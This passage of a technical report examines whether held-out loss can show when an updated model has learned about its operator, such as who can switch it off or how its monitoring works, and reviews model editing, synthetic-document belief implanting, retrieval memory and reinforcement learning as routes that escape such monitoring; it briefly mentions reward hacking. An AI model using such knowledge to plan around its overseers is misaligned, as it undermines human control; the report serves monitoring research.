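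They also got many more correct answers from the same articles by first training the model on questions and articles about other films, and only then on the 256 test articles. This method, which they call pre-instruction-tuning, raised accuracy to 45.4% for the 7B model and 62.7% for the 70B model, or 57% and 75% of the way from the starting score to the ceiling. A version that began with a round of questions alone raised the 7B model's accuracy to 48.1%.

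Practice on other subjects also helped. When the earlier questions and articles were not about films, the 7B model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% after ordinary instruction tuning on the same subjects. A deployed assistant has usually been trained to answer many questions before its first update, so it may gain more usable knowledge from new documents than the original Llama-2 did.

A little practice with questions doesn't seem to be enough to let a model use whatever it has already stored. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the test articles first and then on questions about other films, without those films' articles, it scored 27.1%, no better than with no extra questions. Practice with questions before the test articles seems to change how the model stores new facts. The results from the models with one biography per person are consistent with this, since no amount of fine-tuning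 on questions made most of their facts usable.

Other stored facts are much easier for a model to use. After a model had seen five varied biographies of each person, fine-tuning it on questions about half of the people let it answer nearly all the questions about the rest. Zheng and colleagues' model could also answer questions about the original people again after brief retraining on half of them, though it had been able to answer those questions before.

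A fall in held-out loss is therefore a useful early sign, even if the model can't yet answer questions about what it has learned. The held-out text is worded differently from the training data, so a fall in loss on the tokens that state facts suggests that the model has stored at least some facts in a flexible form. The same users may also mention those facts again in other words, which would provide the varied wording that made facts usable in the biographies.

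An operator can test how close the knowledge is to being usable by adapting the biography experiment. It would fine-tune a separate copy of the updated model on questions about half of the relevant facts, then test it on the other half. Doing the same with a copy of the frozen reference model would show how many correct answers come from guesswork or from learning the question format. If the updated copy does much better than the reference copy, the facts are usable after a small amount of further training, even if the live system currently answers questions about them incorrectly.

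## How closely loss has followed capability across models

The experiments described so far mostly followed single models as they learned particular facts. Researchers have also compared many models to see whether those with lower loss do better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. If they reliably do, a fall in loss on a general-world corpus would suggest growing ability even before anyone had written a question to test it.

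Loss has followed capability closely across models that differ widely in loss and have had similar training. The relationship is much weaker when losses are close together, as they nearly always are when an operator compares versions of one model.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text. They saved copies during training and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whether they came from a small model with a lot of training or a large one with less.

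On four of the sets, which contained exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then rose as the loss fell further. On the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tried smoother measures than accuracy, such as the probability of the right answer, and still found the threshold, so all-or-nothing marking alone doesn't explain it.

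With a threshold like this, a fall in loss from 2.2 to 2.1 would improve a model's results on those exams, but a larger fall from 2.8 to 2.5 would not. A specialised model that starts with a high loss on general text could therefore improve for a long time before its exam results did, which is a reason to track the loss as well.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. An operator can't look up the threshold for its own corpus and would have to train a family of models to find it.

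### Compression and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the loss, in bits per character, of about 30 public base models from many developers on newly collected web pages, program code and mathematical papers. They compared these losses with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, the average score fell almost linearly as loss rose, with a correlation of about −0.95.

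A correlation of −0.95 means that loss accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores between models. That is impressive for models with different designs and training data, but it depends on how widely the models are spread. Suppose the same straight line and the same scatter hold in a group of models whose losses are only a tenth as spread out. Within that group the correlation would be

−0.095 / √(0.095² + 0.312²) ≈ −0.29.

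As fractions of the original spread in scores, the scatter around the line is 0.312 and the remaining trend is 0.095. Loss would then account for less than a tenth of the differences. Anyone who picked two models from this group and predicted that the one with the lower loss would score higher would often be wrong.

### From loss to error rate

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) went a step further in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* and fitted a formula. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They found that the average error rate over a set of tasks followed

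error = ε − k e^(−γL)

where L is the loss, ε is the error rate that a model approaches when its loss is very high, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. With this formula, they predicted the average error of two larger training runs from experiments that used a twentieth of the computation.

Differentiating the formula gives the effect of a small change in loss:

change in error ≈ γ (ε − error) × change in loss

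Suppose ε is 75%, the error rate from guessing among four options, and γ is 1 (both values are invented). If a model with a 45% error rate lowers its loss by 0.03 nats, its error rate should fall by 0.9 percentage points. If a model barely better than guessing, with a 74% error rate, lowers its loss by the same amount, its error rate should fall by only 0.03 points.

The formula works less well for the kind of learning an operator is looking for. In the earlier example, learning facts that affected 200 tokens in a million lowered the average loss by 0.001 nats. For the model with a 45% error rate, the formula predicts an improvement of 0.03 percentage points, or one more right answer in about 3,300 questions. If the questions were about those facts, the real improvement could be far larger. Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to models that had improved at nearly everything together,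 but an update may teach a model a lot about a very narrow subject.

### Where the relationship breaks down

Two models with the same loss can have different abilities even when their later training is the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) produced such models by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. The models that did better on new tasks were "flatter", meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less.

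These experiments used simplified datasets, on which a model can get close to the lowest possible loss. Large models trained on ordinary text rarely get that close, so the effect may be small for them. It could matter more for a specialised model that has trained for a long time on a narrow subject and has little room left to lower its loss there.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on individual tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. In the other cases, it jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse as the loss improved, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different validation text, could change the trend completely.

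This is compatible with the results of Gadre and colleagues, who predicted an average over many tasks, in which the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel. But an operator usually worries about something specific, such as whether the model has learned how its monitoring works, and the evidence for a reliable link with loss is weakest for specific questions like this.

### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

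In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its base models since GPT-3.5, with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that training a model to predict text creates most of its intelligence, and that later steps such as reinforcement learning mainly draw out abilities it already has. If he is right, loss on held-out text would be the best single measure of progress. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity and measures it on its own code.

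| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |

These differences look tiny. If the figures are in nats, the geometric mean probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that solved open problems. Much of that gain may come from a small share of hard tokens.

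Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at each level of loss. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. On his account, a falling loss is a reason to expect new abilities, but it doesn't help in deciding which ones to test for.

Mowshowitz, in thezvi, accepts that loss and ability have moved together, but asks how much of the correlation exists because everything about AI models has been improving over time. The model at 0.76 differed from GPT-4 in much more than its loss, including three more years of work on reasoning, and comparing successive models from one company can't show how much each change contributed.

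OpenAI lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. It misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, its lowest possible value is unknown, it does not correspond to any task people care about, and it is hard to compare across developers because their test text and training data differ. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the lowest possible value, but expects each small drop to come with a larger leap in intelligence.

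In a footnote to the essay, Pachocki says that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. This caveat matters more for specialised models. A protein-design model's loss on OpenAI's code would probably be very high, and a large drop might only mean that the model had been trained on some Python.

Microsoft reports a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on the same code, so its score can be compared with OpenAI's. But this does not show that MAI-2 Base knows the same things as the OpenAI model with a similar score, or that the finished products built on the two models are equally capable.

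### Two changes of pace that don't match

At OpenAI, loss and capability have not sped up and slowed down together. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the company's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

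Models' abilities improved a great deal in those three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's measure, which is based on how long a task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

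In 2026, the mismatch is reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break matching the sudden acceleration in loss. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, so a model can do better on benchmarks with little change in loss. They also suggest that the balance between lower loss and better use of output as sources of progress has shifted over time. This is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

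The fall in loss may also have accelerated less than the factor of seven suggests. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 distorts the earlier part of the record. He also mentions Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

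Loss still has some use despite these mismatches, but they mean that experts can't easily convert a change in loss into a change in ability, even with a general model, a well-known test set and several years of data.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he doesn't think it is enough to set limits on AI development. His main evidence is a set of models with nearly equal loss and very different scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

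| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index is based on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different exams. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark.

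GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit based on loss, because it has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below o1 and o3. A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and score is 0.08, but Huang and colleagues found −0.95. Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Kaplan picked these four to make a point, and their losses span only 0.028. Huang and colleagues also tested base models, whereas the index scores are for finished products. The losses in the table were measured on the underlying base models before reinforcement learning, so they don't reflect anything o1 and o3 gained from that training.

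Loss seems to track capability better when the models compared had similar later training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has lower loss and scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it fits the idea that loss is informative when other things are equal. Other things rarely stay equal for long, however, as in Ivanov's study of 19 open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*.

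### Knowledge may follow loss more closely than ability does

Kaplan and Pachocki are arguing about general capability, but the safety argument here depends more narrowly on how broad a model's knowledge is. A model can get much better at solving problems without learning about any new subject. Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise a long way at constant loss, but they do not show that the range of a model's knowledge can also widen at constant loss.

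Some of OpenAI's results suggest that factual knowledge follows loss more closely. When the company announced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 47% for o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. The model with the lowest loss therefore had the highest SimpleQA score, even though o1 scores higher on Anthropic's index.

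GPT-4o and o1 have equal loss but differ by almost nine points on these questions. Reasoning probably explains part of the gap, since Calderon and colleagues found that it lets models recall facts they have stored but can't produce directly. Loss doesn't measure that improvement, but the improvement matters for the safety argument because it gives the model more facts it can use. Still, three models and one test are weak evidence, and OpenAI presumably also changed the models' training data between releases.

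### A measure that is easy to game

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people are rewarded for hitting a target. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he says that both the training set-up and the evaluation format can change the loss.

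Under a cap, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Making the model overconfident could be enough. In the earlier two-answer example, overconfidence nearly doubled the loss of a model that was right 80% of the time, without removing any knowledge. Changing the layout of the test documents could have a similar effect.

A cap on loss could also lead laboratories to improve models in other ways. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's concern that laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the delay to find better training methods. Faulty rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task, so the cap might increase risk.

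An operator that measures loss only to learn about its own model has no reason to cheat, but a team does have one if a high enough score lets it release an update without further tests. The people who prepare the updates should therefore not choose the test format, and the operator should keep both the raw and the rescaled loss.

### One narrow model that keeps learning

None of these comparisons involved a specialised model that was scored, updated and scored again. That case is easier in some ways. The models of Huang and colleagues differed in design, training data and size, and each difference added scatter around the line. Two versions of one model are nearly the same in these respects, and scoring both on the same documents cancels most of the remaining noise. A fall of 0.03 nats from one version to the next can therefore be a clear sign that something has changed, even though the same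 difference between two developers' models may mean nothing.

It is harder to tell from a fall in loss what has changed in the model. Loss fell by 0.23 nats between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open mathematics problems, and that fall came from training new models on huge and varied collections of text. In the invented example of memos about an operator, the final effect was 0.03 nats, and it came from a few months of one organisation's conversations. The second figure is about an eighth of the first, but it does not represent an eighth of the same gain in capability, because the model in the example had only picked up a little gossip about the night shift.

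Average loss can also hide uneven learning. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that loss on a whole corpus falls smoothly while loss on individual texts suddenly drops and rises, even though the training data was the same random mix throughout. Learning from users' conversations is likely to be more uneven, because their topics follow whatever the organisation is working on that month.

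How much a fall in loss matters also depends on the starting loss. A specialised model probably has a high loss on general text, partly because its training included little ordinary prose. At that level, the first large falls may come from learning grammar and layout, and both Du and colleagues' threshold and Gadre and colleagues' formula suggest that exam scores will hardly change. Later falls could be much smaller but mean much more, so a fall of 0.03 nats might be harmless in the first month and worrying in the twelfth.

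The published comparisons are even less useful for a corpus of operator-related text. No trend across models can establish how much the loss on a laboratory's memos should fall when a model learns who can switch it off.

The operator can measure directly how loss relates to usable knowledge by teaching a copy of its model known amounts of new material. It might train the copy on 10, 100 and then 1,000 invented facts about a fictional laboratory, each stated in varied wording. After each stage, it would measure the copy's loss on fresh memos about the laboratory and ask it questions that require the facts. The resulting curve would hold only for that model, kind of text and training method, so the operator would have to repeat the exercise after switching from, say, ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

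## How a system can gain breadth while its loss stands still

This kind of calibration helps an operator interpret a fall in loss, but not a flat loss. In the earlier examples, dilution and forgetting hid new knowledge in an average. A system can also gain knowledge in ways that hardly affect its predictions of the test texts, however precisely the operator measures the loss.

### Facts written into the weights

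Researchers developed model editing to correct a model's facts without retraining it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that can insert thousands of facts at once. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of baseball".

MEMIT changes a few layers in which the model seems to look up what it knows about a subject. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues treat part of each layer as a lookup table. A vector representing the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector carrying information about it (the value) comes out. The method has three steps:

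1. For each fact, find an internal vector that would make the model give the new answer, whatever text comes before the prompt.
2. Collect the keys that the layer receives for the subjects of the new facts.
3. Change the layer's weights by the amount Δ below, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next layer, so that each layer supplies a similar share of the change.

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, and R is the gap between their target values and the values the layer currently gives. C₀ summarises the keys the layer receives when the model processes ordinary text. Including C₀ penalises any change to the layer's output for these ordinary keys, so most of the change falls on the edited subjects and predictions of other text should stay much the same.

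Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. The model then rated the new answer as more likely than the true one 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time with reworded prompts. The edits also lowered the share of correct preferences for similar subjects from 83.5% to 73.7%. A fluency measure barely changed, from 622.4 to 619.9, but it only detects repetition in text the model writes, so it can't replace held-out loss.

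Yang, Sun and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 2024) did measure perplexity on general text, using sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages. They edited Llama-2 7B with several methods, including MEMIT and its predecessor ROME, which changes a single layer. The table's "hard" facts are 107 that wrecked at least one of three models when ROME inserted each on its own.

| Edits to Llama-2 7B | Perplexity | Change in loss (nats) |
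|---|---|---|
| None | 37.25 | |
| One ordinary fact, ROME | 37.25 | 0.00 |
| The most damaging single fact, ROME | 7,751 | +5.3 |
| 107 ordinary facts in sequence, ROME | 37.5 | +0.007 |
| 107 ordinary facts in sequence, MEMIT | 99.8 | +1.0 |
| 107 hard facts in sequence, ROME | 119 billion | +21.9 |
| 107 hard facts in sequence, MEMIT | 68,500 | +7.5 |

An operator watching for a fall in loss would have seen either no change or a rise. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity as a quick way to detect a model that editing has broken, and it works well for that. Only 21 single edits broke Llama-2, many of them about names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Held-out loss is therefore much better for detecting edits that break a model than edits that succeed.

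MEMIT did worse than ROME on ordinary facts here, possibly because Meng and colleagues designed it to insert facts in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also found that repeated MEMIT edits gradually disturbed other facts in GPT-J. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) say this kind of forgetting happens because such methods fit the new facts too closely and the edited weights keep growing. By limiting both, they made 10,000 edits in sequence without lowering the model's scores on other tasks.

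Measuring the loss on newly written statements of the inserted facts should reveal such edits. MEMIT stores facts in one direction only, so the statements should give each fact in both directions, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". An operator that made the edits already has a list of the inserted facts. Otherwise, the operator has to work out from the update data what the model might have learned.

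### Facts taught through synthetic documents

Models often make limited use of edited facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, and found that models often learned one aspect of a fact without applying it more widely. Synthetic document finetuning worked much better. In this method, a language model writes varied news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the target model trains on them.

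Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether models used such facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the implanted facts and defended them through four rounds of argument with another model. The method was less reliable for obvious falsehoods. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

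The most plausible facts, especially those about events after the model's original training, were the hardest to distinguish from genuine knowledge inside the model. Most facts about an operator's staff and procedures would be similar, since they contradict nothing the model already believes.

The training mix was 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions. The web pages probably also help keep the loss on general text steady, although the experiments were mainly about belief.

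Developers already train models on synthetic documents. Anthropic does this as part of aligning Claude with the company's written principles. The method has side effects, though they are getting smaller. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that training a finished assistant on synthetic documents made it worse at other tasks and more likely to treat invented things as real. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

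Their solution, called grafting, is to train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting weight change to the assistant. In a test with five false claims, grafting implanted the beliefs slightly less strongly (82 against 93 on a scale of 100) but avoided 94% of the loss in capability. An operator therefore can't rely on a drop in capability to detect that a model has learned something new.

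Nutter and colleagues' belief measure could be useful for monitoring. They gave the model a prompt such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". For invented names that appeared in the synthetic documents, Qwen's average belief that they were real rose from 25% to at least 95%. An operator could ask the same question about its internal projects and monitoring tools. It would also need made-up names as a control, because the gap in belief between real and made-up names shrank from 87 to 31 percentage points after direct training.

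### Notes, search tools and long prompts

A system can also gain knowledge without changing its weights. Suppose an assistant saves the note "Imran approves updates on Thursdays" after a conversation. The model's loss measured without the note stays the same, but the system can now use the note to answer questions about who approves updates and to plan around his schedule.

Li and Goyal's results show how much a search tool can add. Without new training or retrieval, their two models picked the new fact out of four options at most 26% of the time. When they could search the articles, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the best model trained on the articles. The test favours search, because the questions contained wording from the articles. On harder questions that required applying the new fact, answers based on search results reflected it only 16.8% of the time, but the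 trained models did much worse.

Text in a long prompt works in the same way while it stays there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, when challenged, models gave up false facts from the prompt more easily than those learned from synthetic documents, even after special training to accept the prompt's contents. But Slocum and colleagues found that models given a fact in the prompt used it in practical tasks. A system can therefore act on a note about its operator even if someone could argue it out of believing the note.

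To measure this kind of knowledge, the operator has to score the whole system with its memory and search tools switched on. Even then, the loss changes only if the search finds something relevant to a test passage. If a system has 5,000 notes and uses 40 of them during the test, the other 4,960 don't affect the loss. To test those, the operator can draw some at random, have someone restate them in new words, and score the restatements with and without the memory. Live web search results change, so a score reflects only what the search found that day.

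### Lower perplexity without better answers

Adding a memory can also lower the loss a lot without making the system much more capable. The clearest examples are nearest-neighbour language models, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced. The model first reads a collection of text and stores an entry for every token, consisting of a vector for the preceding text and the token that followed. When it later predicts a token, it looks up the stored entries whose preceding text was most similar and mixes their next tokens into its own prediction:

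p(token) = λ p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) p_model(token)

The setting λ controls how much weight the memory gets. Khandelwal and colleagues added a memory to a model without training it further, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 18.65 to 16.12, a drop in loss of 0.15 nats. When they gave a model trained on Wikipedia a memory built from books, its perplexity on other books fell from 34.84 to 20.47, a drop of 0.53 nats. The memory helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

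A few tokens can produce most of such a fall, as an invented example shows. Suppose λ is 0.25, and the model alone gives the name "Imran" a probability of 1% while the stored entries give it 90%. The combined probability is 23%, so the loss on the name falls from 4.6 to 1.5 nats. For an ordinary word, the model gives 50% and the entries 30%, so the combined probability is 45% and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.80 nats. With nine ordinary words for every name, the average loss still falls by 0.22 nats, even though predictions are worse for 90% of the tokens.

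*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found a similar pattern in real text. Adding a memory to the model reduced perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but improved the predictions of only 42% of tokens. Three professional editors and English teachers compared 45 pairs of passages written with and without the memory. They preferred the version without it 51% of the time, so the fall in perplexity did not visibly improve the writing.

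Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) repeated the experiment with three newer models in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. A memory built largely from Wikipedia and news reduced Llama-2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74. But the model's score on Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, fell slightly from 23.2 to 22.5, and its score on school mathematics fell from 14.8 to 12.1. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The memory contained both facts, but the search found only actors from *Stargate SG-1*.

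Another version always included the right answer among the retrieved entries. For Llama-3 8B on Natural Questions, perplexity fell from 113 to 9, but the score rose only to 46.4.

Most current systems add retrieved documents to the prompt instead of mixing probabilities, which lets the model reason about the documents. Li and Goyal's 93% result shows how well this can work. But if the loss falls when the operator switches on a system's memory, the operator should still test whether the system can use that memory to answer questions.

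### Better use of stored knowledge

Training can also help a model use what it already knows. Reinforcement learning is good at this, and the way it works helps explain why the loss on ordinary text may hardly change. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the training makes the better ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare the quantities that the two methods minimise:

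supervised: −E[ln π(y|x)], where y comes from an outside source

reinforcement: −E[A(x, y) ln π(y|x)], where y comes from the model

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and A is how much more reward that answer earned than the model's other answers to the question. Training can rarely reward an answer that the model almost never gives, so reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among answers that were already fairly likely.

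Shenfeld and colleagues trained many copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Reinforcement learning improved the models at the new task while barely changing their scores on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning could achieve similar gains, but it lowered the benchmark scores much more.

How much the model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the original model. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

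If the original model wrote the test text, then p in the earlier formula for expected loss is that model's probabilities, and the expected rise in loss after training is exactly the divergence, D(π₀‖π). A small divergence therefore means a small rise in loss. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task, whereas an operator's test texts are about other things and were written by people. The loss on those texts would probably also stay nearly flat, but this isn't certain.

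*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined how individual token probabilities change after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Only a small share of tokens changed meaningfully, but the performance gains depended on those tokens. A model might learn, for example, to stop and check its work partway through a calculation. Newspaper articles and staff memos contain few such decision points, so this change would have little effect on the model's average loss on them.

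Training on human preferences is an exception, since Li, Shi and colleagues found that it tends to raise perplexity on ordinary text. This rise could hide a gain in knowledge just as a flat loss could.

To measure what reasoning adds, the operator can change the scoring rule by asking a question, letting the model write out its reasoning several times and then measuring the probability of the right answer after each attempt:

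loss after reasoning = −ln[(1/n) Σ p(answer | question, reasoning i)]

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% when it has to reply immediately, so its loss is 3.9 nats. When it reasons first, in four separate attempts, the probabilities are 90%, 90%, 90% and 2%. Their average is 68%, so the loss is only 0.39 nats. The operator should test the frozen copy the same way, because the released model may already have been able to work out the answer. Repeated reasoning takes more compute, so the operator would probably do this only for a short list of questions.

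### Whether better recall counts as breadth

A model that gets better at algebra has become more capable without learning about a new subject. But if training lets it recall a fact it had stored but couldn't produce, such as who runs its operator's night shift, its usable knowledge has grown. If it couldn't previously answer any questions about the operator, its breadth has grown too. By this definition, better recall counts as a gain in breadth when it makes knowledge outside the model's task usable.

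Recall through reasoning matters much more for a general model that developers have adapted to a narrow task than for a system whose original training was narrow. The general model may have stored many facts that it can recall only by reasoning, while the narrowly trained system has little other knowledge to recall. An operator that relies on the model's ignorance should therefore find out what it can recall with reasoning at release, before any updates.

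Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use a search tool better. The model may learn to try a second query when the first one fails, and so find documents it would have missed. The system then has more usable knowledge, even though neither the model's stored facts nor the contents of the search tool have changed.

### Knowledge that the test texts do not cover

A test corpus can reveal only the kinds of knowledge it samples. For example, some of the small models trained by Marek, Cho and colleagues learned Spanish without getting worse at English, so their loss on an English corpus would not have shown the improvement. A company with an office in Madrid should include Spanish text, and it could translate part of its operator-related corpus fairly cheaply.

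New knowledge of one subject can even raise the loss on another. When Geng and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B the memory built largely from Wikipedia and news, its perplexity on mathematics textbooks rose from 7.90 to 8.75, a loss increase of 0.10 nats. The loss rose because the memory kept supplying unhelpful words; the model had not forgotten any mathematics. An operator who tested only on mathematics would have seen the score get worse even though the system had gained access to a large amount of general text.

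Private facts are harder to cover because the people who prepare the corpus may not know them. A user might mention, for example, that the server room's door code is the founder's birthday. To find such facts, the preparers could take a random sample of conversations from the data used for each update, list the facts unrelated to the model's task and write new sentences stating them. The updated model and the frozen copy would then both score those sentences. The file of sentences would be sensitive, and the operator would have to keep it out of later training.

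A model that takes photographs as input could learn to recognise a member of staff or the layout of a building while its loss on text stays the same. Measuring its loss on a caption when it is also given the photograph would detect some of this learning.

A model may also combine facts it already has. Suppose it knew at release that Imran alone approves updates and that Imran takes August off. If later training makes it better at reasoning, it may work out, without learning any new facts, that nobody can approve an update in August. The operator can test a few important combinations, but 1,000 facts form 499,500 pairs, and nobody will think of most of the useful ones in advance.

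Finally, a model may have knowledge that shows only under particular conditions, in which case a test under ordinary conditions would miss it.

### Which routes a better measurement would catch

Better test texts or a different scoring rule would reveal many of these gains:

| How the system gains knowledge | Change to the measurement |
|---|---|
| Facts edited or trained into the weights | Score new statements of facts taken from the edits or update data |
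| Saved notes and document search | Score the whole system, including statements based on a random sample of notes |
| Better recall through reasoning | Score the right answer after the model has reasoned |
| Other languages | Add text in those languages |
| Private facts that users mention | Write test sentences from a sample of each update's data |
| Known combinations of facts | Ask questions that require the combination, with reasoning allowed |

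These changes make the check use more resources, and most require the operator to have some idea of what the system might have learned. It is therefore easier to confirm a suspicion about a particular subject than to rule out knowledge in general.

Loss on text cannot detect a model's ability to recognise a face or a building if the model never expresses that ability in words. It also cannot measure everything a live search tool might later find, or the conclusions a system could draw from facts nobody has thought to combine. A list of the sites and files a search tool has permission to open is better evidence of what it could find than any loss. To assess recognition and inference, the operator needs tests in which the system looks at pictures or solves unfamiliar problems, and even those can only sample what it can do.

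## Turning the measure into a rule for when to test further

After each update, an operator cannot question a system about everything it might have learned. Held-out loss takes little computation, so the operator can check it every time and use the result to decide when to run more demanding tests.

A similar arrangement already works for the simpler problem of detecting whether a company has quietly changed the model behind its commercial interface. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 live services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for a test using 100 algebra questions. In trials on deliberately altered models, the cheap check detected changes at least as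 well. It doesn't reveal what has changed, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest using its alarms to start a closer investigation.

An operator who updates its own model already knows that it has changed, but held-out loss can also indicate whether the model got better at predicting text about a particular subject.

### The procedure

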